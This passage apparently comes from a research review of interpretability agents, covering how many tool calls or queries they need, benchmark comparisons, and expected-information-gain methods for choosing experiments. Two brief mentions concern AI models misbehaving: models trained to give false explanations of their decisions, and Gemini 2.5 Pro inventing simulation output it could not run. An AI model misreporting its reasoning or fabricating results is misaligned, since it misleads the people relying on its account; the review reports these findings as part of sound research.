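| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
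| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's results do not support their conclusion that refinement consistently beats the one-shot explanation. A refined version came first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model, but four of the five candidates were refined versions. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time, and if refinement reliably helped, it would do so more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% is almost exactly what chance predicts, and Claude 4 Sonnet's 83% is 50 features out of 60, two more than chance predicts. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot explanation came first about twice as often as chance predicts.

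The system may still be useful, since choosing the best of five explanations should work better than accepting the first. In one case, the original explanation described a feature as responding to talk of technology and troubleshooting, while all four revisions correctly described the texts as informal French. Directly comparing the original explanation with the last revision, on texts that weren't written for either, would show whether such cases are typical.

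### Fourteen calls and no consistent gain

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent, which averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, with a one-shot version that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. The one-shot version received the results of every tool on ten prompts, including patching experiments with randomly chosen alternatives, and wrote its explanation immediately. On six circuits that researchers had already explained, the agent did not do consistently better.

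The comparison can't settle whether the agent's experiments were useful, because it measures agreement with published explanations. GPT-5 read each new explanation and chose the published description that matched it best. The circuits have between two and seven groups of components, so a correct match conveys at most 2.8 bits. On the circuit with two groups, random matching would be right half the time. If an agent's vague description already matched the right group, using extra calls to work out exactly when a head fires would not change its score.

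The published explanations may also be wrong or incomplete, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. Another example involves prompts that list which object is in which box and include a question about one box. Researchers had described a large group of heads as fetching the object in that box, but both the agent and the one-shot version found heads in the group that didn't consistently do so. An agent loses points for discovering such an exception.

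A model may also have memorised the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the task with Mary and John, it listed heads by layer and number and described their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. For the task with boxes, Claude didn't recall the published work but guessed a similar mechanism. Because these tasks are well known and have few plausible mechanisms, a good guess can look like a discovery.

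To find out how much memory contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Both the agent and the one-shot version got clearly worse when more than 70% of the mix was shuffled, so they were using the evidence. Below that, their accuracy hardly changed. Either memory made up for the lost evidence or the results contained much more information than the scoring required. In either case, a few more experiments probably wouldn't raise the score.

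Finally, the score for an explanation doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. The agent often tested whether its idea held in new situations, for example by replacing people with companies. An explanation that has passed such tests deserves more trust than an identical one-shot guess.

Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no published explanation. They swap the weights of two heads and record how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are higher when interchangeable heads are grouped together. Averaged over five tasks, the agent's groups scored −0.01 and the one-shot version's −0.03, while the published groups scored 0.13 and random ones −0.24. So the agent did barely better than the one-shot version on this measure too, although it assesses only how the heads are grouped, not how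 well they are described.

### Two, five or ten tool calls

*Would this change your answer?* varies how many tool calls the same agent may make on the same questions. The questions are about the causes of a model's behaviour, not individual components. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a transcript and estimates the probability that a given edit to the prompt would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and one proposed edit was to rename them "a" and "b".

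The agent can also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and the SAE tool lists the features active at chosen tokens. The table shows how much each tool changed the agent's score on 1,294 claims compared with reading the transcript alone. The score is the probability that the agent rates a true claim above a false one.

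| Tool | 2 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| SAE features | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Reading 64 tokens per call instead of 16 made no difference either. Replacing Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results, and automatically tuning the prompts and settings overnight did not help.

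The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but they almost never connected the two. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The agent still had to guess the connection, as it did when it had only the transcript.

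An intervention reveals the connection directly. When a different agent renamed the parameters and sampled 30 new answers, the error fell from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30. The experimenters barred the predicting agent from intervening this way because doing so would have given it the answer. The flat results therefore show that more readings can't replace an intervention, but not whether an agent would gain from extra interventions.

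### Ten examples that can't contain the answer

In other cases, the agent does have too few queries. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each input has ten fields, such as colour and year, and the rule is a decision tree that depends on one to four of them. GPT-5.1 sees the model's decisions on ten random inputs and writes down the rule it infers. Another model then applies that rule to the remaining 90 inputs.

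The counting bound shows which of these rules ten examples could identify. The bits in the second column are calculated from the number of possible rules, assuming for simplicity that each field divides the inputs at one fixed point and that exactly half of a tree's branches end in a yes. The other columns show accuracy on the remaining inputs for models that were not trained to explain themselves. RelP uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision, and GPT-5.1 received these RelP estimates for the same ten inputs.

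| Fields in the rule | Bits needed | Ten examples only | Program with the same examples | Examples and RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 94.4% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 7 | 83.9% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 13 | 64.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 21 | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.8% |

Ten yes-or-no responses carry at most 10 bits, so they can't identify most rules with three or four fields, however well an agent interprets them. The program's results in the fourth column confirm that interpretation isn't the main problem. The program finds decision trees that fit all ten examples and combines their votes to classify each new input. Although it is built for rules that are trees, and GPT-5.1 isn't told the rule's form, the program's average accuracy is only 77.1%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.1. The difference is within the margin of error.

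Richer responses to the same ten inputs helped somewhat. RelP raised average accuracy to 79.7% and simple gradients raised it to 77.9%. SAE features, circuit tracing and a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers did not improve it. Zhong and colleagues found that these outputs mostly reflect which fields are present and their values, which the agent can already see in the input. Gradients instead track which fields affect the decision. The ranking of the methods stayed the same with 3 to 50 examples.

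Asking the model for its reasons can help more than any internal tool. Adding the start of the model's own explanation raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% for models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1% for models trained to give false explanations. An agent that doesn't know which kind of model it has can't tell in advance whether this extra query will help.

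### When experiments fail before they return anything

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of remembered answers by using 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, so the correct role of each of the 163 components is known. The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE proposes another. It writes the code for every experiment itself.

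| Model | Component descriptions | Whole task identified | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column shows the average score, where a wrong description scores 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed or finished without resolving the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. A crashed experiment uses up an attempt and produces no information about the component, so the number of tool calls can greatly overstate the number of queries an agent made.

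HyVE can also work on an ordinary model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers. GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These results cover only one circuit, and the models may have encountered published work on it.

### Too few queries, poor queries or poor reading

The agent most clearly had too few queries in *Pando*, where it could request at most ten examples and the harder rules needed at least thirteen. Agents that choose when to stop seem to seldom fail for lack of queries. In SAEScientist-Bench, the reference feature failed to come up in at most 3 of Claude Opus 5's 60 searches and at most 6 of Claude Sonnet 5's. Opus submitted it in only 25 searches and Sonnet in only 24, so in most of the others they had found the feature but did not submit it.

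Some of those choices were reasonable. For property listings, the feature that agents chose most often steered the model more than twice as strongly as the reference. But this was unusual. On the 13 tasks where every agent chose a feature other than the reference at least once, these alternatives had average steering scores of only 10 to 20.

Some agents fail because their queries could not have revealed their mistakes. Reading more activations couldn't show whether renaming two parameters would prevent an error, and HyVE's incomplete tests left hypotheses unresolved. An agent in this position needs a different experiment, and a larger query budget helps only if the agent uses it to try one.

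The most direct explanation for Opus 5 choosing the Portuguese feature and GLM-5.2 choosing the clinical one is that they misread their results, because both had already received the response that counted against their choice. Comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 suggests that such mistakes limit how much extra tests help. Opus 5 tested almost six times as many features per search but submitted the reference feature only one more time than Sonnet 5 did. Among the searches where the reference feature came up, Sonnet 5 left it untested in 21 and Opus 5 in only 5. However, Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then chose another in 27 searches, compared with 9 for Sonnet 5.

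## Methods that reduce the number of queries

A language model may generate good experiments but fail to pick the one that best separates its explanations. Since 2024, researchers have built systems in which the model proposes explanations and experiments, and a program chooses which experiment to run, usually by expected information gain (EIG). In guessing games, these systems more than doubled the success rates of some older models with the same number of questions. Stronger models may gain less, and some queries take so few resources that choosing them carefully isn't worth the effort.

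### The propose-and-score loop

Most of the systems follow the same steps:

1. The language model writes several hypotheses that fit the responses so far.
2. It writes candidate queries, often with the hypotheses in view.
3. For every pair of hypothesis and query, the model or a program estimates the probability of each response.
4. A program uses these probabilities to compute the EIG of each query.
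5. The agent runs the query with the highest EIG.
6. The program lowers the weight of hypotheses that predicted the response badly, or removes them, and the model writes replacements.

Choudhury and colleagues had language models play 20 Questions this way. After learning, for example, that the person it must guess is a man born in the 20th century, the model lists candidates such as Barack Obama and Elvis Presley. It estimates how probable each earlier answer would be for each candidate. The program discards any candidate for whom an actual answer was too improbable and weights the rest equally. The model then writes questions meant to split the list, and the program asks the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG). When only one candidate is left, it asks whether that is the person.

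*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes an early version of the loop. The system keeps a small set of rules in ordinary English and weights each one by how short it is and how well it fits the data. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit worst and keeps the best ones unchanged. It also proposes experiments that would support or refute each rule, and a program picks among them.

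In one test, the system had to find out which objects switch on a machine. After seven experiments, it correctly predicted the machine's response to every combination of eight objects in seven of 20 tasks. A language model working alone never did this, and a version of the system that generated its rules in batches and then refined them did so in three tasks, only four fewer.

In the other test, a game called Zendo, players find a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks and then classify eight new arrangements. Guessing would get four right on average. The system averaged 6.55, people 5.26 and the language model alone 4.60. When the system allowed for rules with exceptions, its score fell to 5.35, because the hidden rules had none. SAE features have exceptions, so an interpretability agent probably can't assume that rules are exact.

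The same study found that language models were good at proposing and revising rules, but that the experiments they proposed did not consistently beat random ones.

### What each part adds in 20 Questions

Kobalczyk and colleagues use a simpler score than full expected information gain (EIG). Their program samples possible solutions to an ambiguous task and asks the question that splits them most evenly. This worked better than having the model reason directly about which question to ask, both in 20 Questions and in writing code.

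Choudhury and colleagues compared an even split with full EIG and removed parts of their system one at a time. The table shows how often the player had the right answer after 20 questions, averaged over six language models from 2024. Each category had 100 targets.

| Who chooses the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, freely | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| The model, after writing out its reasoning | 44% | 41% | 34% |
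| The model, from a list of candidate questions | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| A program, by most even split | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| A program, by EIG | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| A program, by EIG, with unchecked hypotheses | 33% | 29% | 18% |

The third and fifth rows differ only in whether the model or the program chooses among the candidate questions, so the program's scoring accounts for a gain of 22 to 39 percentage points. These models chose less well than the program even when the candidates were good.

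Full EIG also scored much higher than the even split. The difference comes almost entirely from the subtracted term in the EIG formula, which lowers the score of questions like the one about thrash metal. A version that allowed for uncertain answers but left out this term scored 76%, 55% and 42%, about the same as the even split. Including the term requires no extra model calls, because the program already has the probabilities it needs.

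The last row shows that EIG doesn't help when the list of hypotheses is bad. In this version, the program didn't check the models' suggestions against earlier answers. The models often suggested targets that those answers had already ruled out, and became too confident too early. The program therefore chose questions that distinguished between wrong candidates, and the results were about as poor as with no scoring.

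Which probabilities the model supplies also matters. Choudhury and colleagues normally ask how likely each answer is for a given target. When they instead asked how likely each target would be after a given answer, success fell to 61%, 39% and 28%. For a component, this suggests asking the model whether a feature for pets would fire on a given text, then using Bayes' rule to update the hypotheses from the component's response.

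The advantage was smaller for recommending films after five questions about a person's taste. Descriptions of taste are more like explanations of a feature than animals or celebrities are, because they overlap and have no natural list.

### Better questions in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether better questions lead to better decisions. A player searches for hidden ships on a board of 64 squares, with up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots. A program translates each candidate question into Python and runs it on many boards that are still possible to estimate the probability of a yes. It uses this probability to calculate the question's expected information gain (EIG). The calculation assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, so no question can have an EIG above 0.53 bits.

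Picking the best of up to ten candidate questions raised the average expected information gain by as much as 0.227 bits per question, and to as much as 94% of the maximum. If both figures describe the same model, its unaided questions averaged about 0.27 bits, or half the maximum. Without this selection, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's revealed nothing. Picking the best candidate cut these shares to 0.2% and 1.2%. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

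However, the better questions gave the two weaker models more information without much improving their shots. Their targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many shots hit with how many ship squares the player found, rose by less than 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask a question, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 by itself and did not improve significantly with the program's questions or shots.

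With the full program, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in about two thirds of simulated contests, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. In the game Guess Who?, using the program for both questions and guesses raised the success rate from 30% to 72% for Llama-4-Scout and from 62% to 90% for GPT-4o.

An interpretability agent could waste good queries in the same way. Claude Opus 5 ran the right contrast for a Portuguese feature and then misread the result. Choosing better texts would not have prevented this error, but a program that updates the probabilities after each response might have. GPT-5's results also suggest that agents built on late-2026 models may gain less from scored queries than the 20 Questions results imply.

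### Choosing experiments and extending the list

A program playing Battleship can generate possible boards from the rules. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a neural network component, so a system may need to add hypotheses as it runs experiments. Most published comparisons do not separate the benefit of adding hypotheses from the benefit of choosing experiments well.

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence about choosing experiments, and it uses no language model. Its system tries to discover how a simulated learner makes decisions. On each trial, the learner picks one of several options and may get a reward. An experiment specifies in advance which options will earn a reward on each trial. The hypotheses are small neural networks trained on the data so far, with penalties that keep their structure simple. To choose an experiment, a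 program starts with random rewards, flips them one at a time, and keeps each flip that makes the networks disagree more about what the learner will do.

The researchers then used the same fitting method on data from chosen and random experiments, so only the experiments differed. After 100 chosen experiments, all eight runs recovered the correct structure of each of two learners. Matching this took 1,000 random experiments. Experiments of a type designed by experts also took 1,000 for one learner and never reached the same success rate for the other. Taking all their measures together, Éltető and colleagues estimated that choosing experiments reduced the number needed by a factor of 5 to 10.

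In earlier work, random experiments beat deliberately chosen ones because every hypothesis under consideration was wrong. A program that maximises disagreement between wrong hypotheses can use all its queries on distinctions that don't matter.

In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar et al., 2026), language models write new hypotheses throughout the search. A small model suggests many mechanisms, and a larger one selects a main hypothesis, some rivals and the conditions where their predictions might differ. The system runs the experiment on which the predictions differ most. Once one hypothesis fits reliably, even on resampled data, the system switches to experiments that improve the estimates of that hypothesis's constants.

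In one benchmark, the task is to find the formula for the speed of a chemical reaction. The next table shows how often the system and Bayesian experimental design each found the right formula. Bayesian experimental design chose experiments well but considered only a limited class of formulas.

| Reactions | Bayesian design | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 56% |
| Medium | 19% | 22% |
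| Hard | 0% | 43% |

This pattern suggests that a fixed list is best when it contains the answer and useless otherwise. But there is little evidence on the hard reactions. Bayesian design's overall score of 31.58% corresponds to 12 of 38 reactions, and its scores by difficulty imply that only three of the 38 were hard. LLM-AutoSciLab's scores are consistent with the full set of 57 reactions, including 21 hard ones.

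Choosing experiments by disagreement also contributed to the results, since performance dropped substantially on all three benchmarks when Kabra and colleagues removed it. The strongest rival methods that choose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the full system. But the paper also reports that the second-best method failed to match it on two of the benchmarks even with five times as many experiments, which is hard to reconcile with that range.

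*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) separates the roles more strictly. The language model only proposes formulas, and numerical methods fit them, weight them and choose the experiments for which the formulas' predictions differ most. If the best formula fits badly, the program sends the data to the language model and requests new formulas. In one run on a chemical reaction, this happened after the 6th and 15th experiments. The second time, one of the new formulas sharply reduced the prediction error. More experiments could not have done this if every earlier formula was inadequate.

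Murphy isolated the effect of the experiments by having a language model predict new outcomes directly from data, once using experiments it had chosen itself and once using those Model Discovery Agent had chosen. The full system beat both versions on all three main benchmarks, so good experiments alone don't explain its advantage. But the system also used numerical fitting, which the language model lacked, and the main experiments didn't include a version with a fixed list of hypotheses, so they don't measure the benefit of adding hypotheses. Measuring that would take four versions of the same system, combining a fixed or growing list with random or chosen experiments.

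How the program interprets the data can matter as much as either. On one simulated neuron, Murphy gave two versions of the program the same formulas and the same ten experiments. The prediction error was 0.38 for the version that allowed for random behaviour inside the neuron and 7.41 for the one that didn't.

A program that adds hypotheses to its list only after a bad fit can miss the correct one. For example, if the cat feature really responds to contentment but every response so far fits "cats in any wording", the program won't request new hypotheses. An agent should therefore use some queries to test texts that it didn't select by EIG, such as random excerpts on which the feature fires.

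### Can the program trust the model's probabilities?

All of these calculations depend on probabilities, and several of the systems get them from a language model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities are suitable for such calculations.

A model's probability estimates contradict each other if it gives different probabilities for the same event in two wordings, or a higher probability for a narrow event than for a broader one that includes it. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half of the answers contradicted each other for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in one. An agent should therefore ask for related probabilities in the same chat.

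The next test, set in an invented world called ProteinWorld, checked whether models update their beliefs correctly. The model has up to six experiments to identify a protein from a list of eight, and it is given the probability of each result for each protein. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was far lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments, by an average of more than 30 percentage points. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program.

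A harder version has no exact formula for the probabilities, so the solver has to estimate them by simulation. The table shows an example with four proteins after two experiments.

| Protein | Bayesian program | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
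| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

When Gemini could not run code, it correctly decided that it needed a simulation but made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of zero, which no later evidence could have raised. When it could run code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need strict controls like those of Choudhury and colleagues, because the models did about as well when they updated the probabilities themselves. The researchers still recommend keeping a written record of the probabilities, so that the agent stays consistent between conversations and people can inspect its beliefs.

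These results show that models can do the arithmetic, but not that their predictions about components are right. ProteinWorld supplies the probability of every result. In the study's version of 20 Questions, the program compares the model's beliefs with the model's earlier predictions, so a model with consistently wrong ideas about animals would pass the test. An interpretability agent has to estimate the probabilities itself, such as how likely a feature for pets is to fire on a given text. If it estimates 0.99 for texts that activate the feature only 85% of the time, the program will discard true hypotheses after a single text fails to activate the feature. Researchers could check such estimates against features whose correct descriptions they know.

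### How the loop could work on an SAE feature

None of these eight studies tested EIG selection on a neuron, SAE feature or attention head in a real network. In interpretability agents such as MAIA, SAGE and HyVE, the language model chooses each query. The EIG selection loop would be easy to adapt, however, because a sample text can serve as a candidate query.

The agent could start with a few texts that activate the feature and ask the model for eight hypotheses. It would then collect perhaps 200 candidate texts, including random excerpts, edited versions of the activating texts and sentences written to distinguish between hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the model would estimate the probability that the feature fires on each text. A short program could replace the model for simple hypotheses, such as one about the letters "cat".

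Suppose the eight hypotheses about the cat feature are equally likely, and for each one the model outputs 0.9 if a text fits the hypothesis, 0.1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the fit is uncertain.

| Text | Hypotheses that predict a yes | Entropy of the response | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kitten purred in the garden | C, D, E, H | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| A wolf howls at the moon | E | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| A jaguar is outside the bank | unclear for C and E | 0.72 | 0.12 |
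| The cat slept on the bed | all eight | 0.47 | 0 |

The jaguar could be an animal or a car, so the model can't predict whether a feature for cats (C) would fire, or whether one for any animal (E) would. The response is as uncertain as for the wolf text, but the jaguar text has less than half the expected information gain (EIG).

After each response, the program would update the eight probabilities by Bayes' rule and rescore the remaining texts. It could reuse the model's predictions, because a hypothesis's prediction for a text doesn't depend on earlier responses. If every remaining hypothesis had given the observed response a low probability, the agent would ask for new hypotheses. Each new hypothesis would need 200 predictions and a check against all the responses so far.

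### When to run every text instead

Scoring 200 texts under eight hypotheses takes 1,600 predictions. If each prompt covers one hypothesis and 50 texts, the agent makes 32 calls to the language model. Reading the feature on all 200 texts takes 200 forward passes, which the agent can run in a few batches.

The agent also needs predictions to update its probabilities after a response. With the same 1,600 predictions, it could run all 200 texts and learn from 200 responses instead of a handful. Once it has made the predictions, running only the best few texts saves almost nothing and loses the evidence from the rest.

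Instead of selecting texts carefully, an agent can choose them at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selected text yields 0.5 bits, a random one yields 0.05 bits and the agent needs 3 bits. Selection takes 6 queries and 1,600 predictions, while random choice takes 60 queries and 480 predictions. Selection saves 54 queries but requires 1,120 more predictions, so it saves compute only if one query uses more than about 21 predictions do.

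Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that choosing a question takes almost no effort compared with getting the answer. That is reasonable when a person answers, but not when the answer takes a single forward pass on a short text, which usually requires much less compute than choosing the question. The assumption is more plausible for interventions. If the agent steers a model, samples 30 answers and has another model grade each one, one query takes 60 model calls. Patching many groups of heads over hundreds of prompts can also take enough compute to justify careful selection, although a language model may be worse at predicting the effect of a patch than at predicting whether a feature fires on a sentence.

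For readings, the agent could put the same effort into writing varied texts for which its hypotheses make different predictions. It can then run all of them and use a program to update the probability of each hypothesis after every response.
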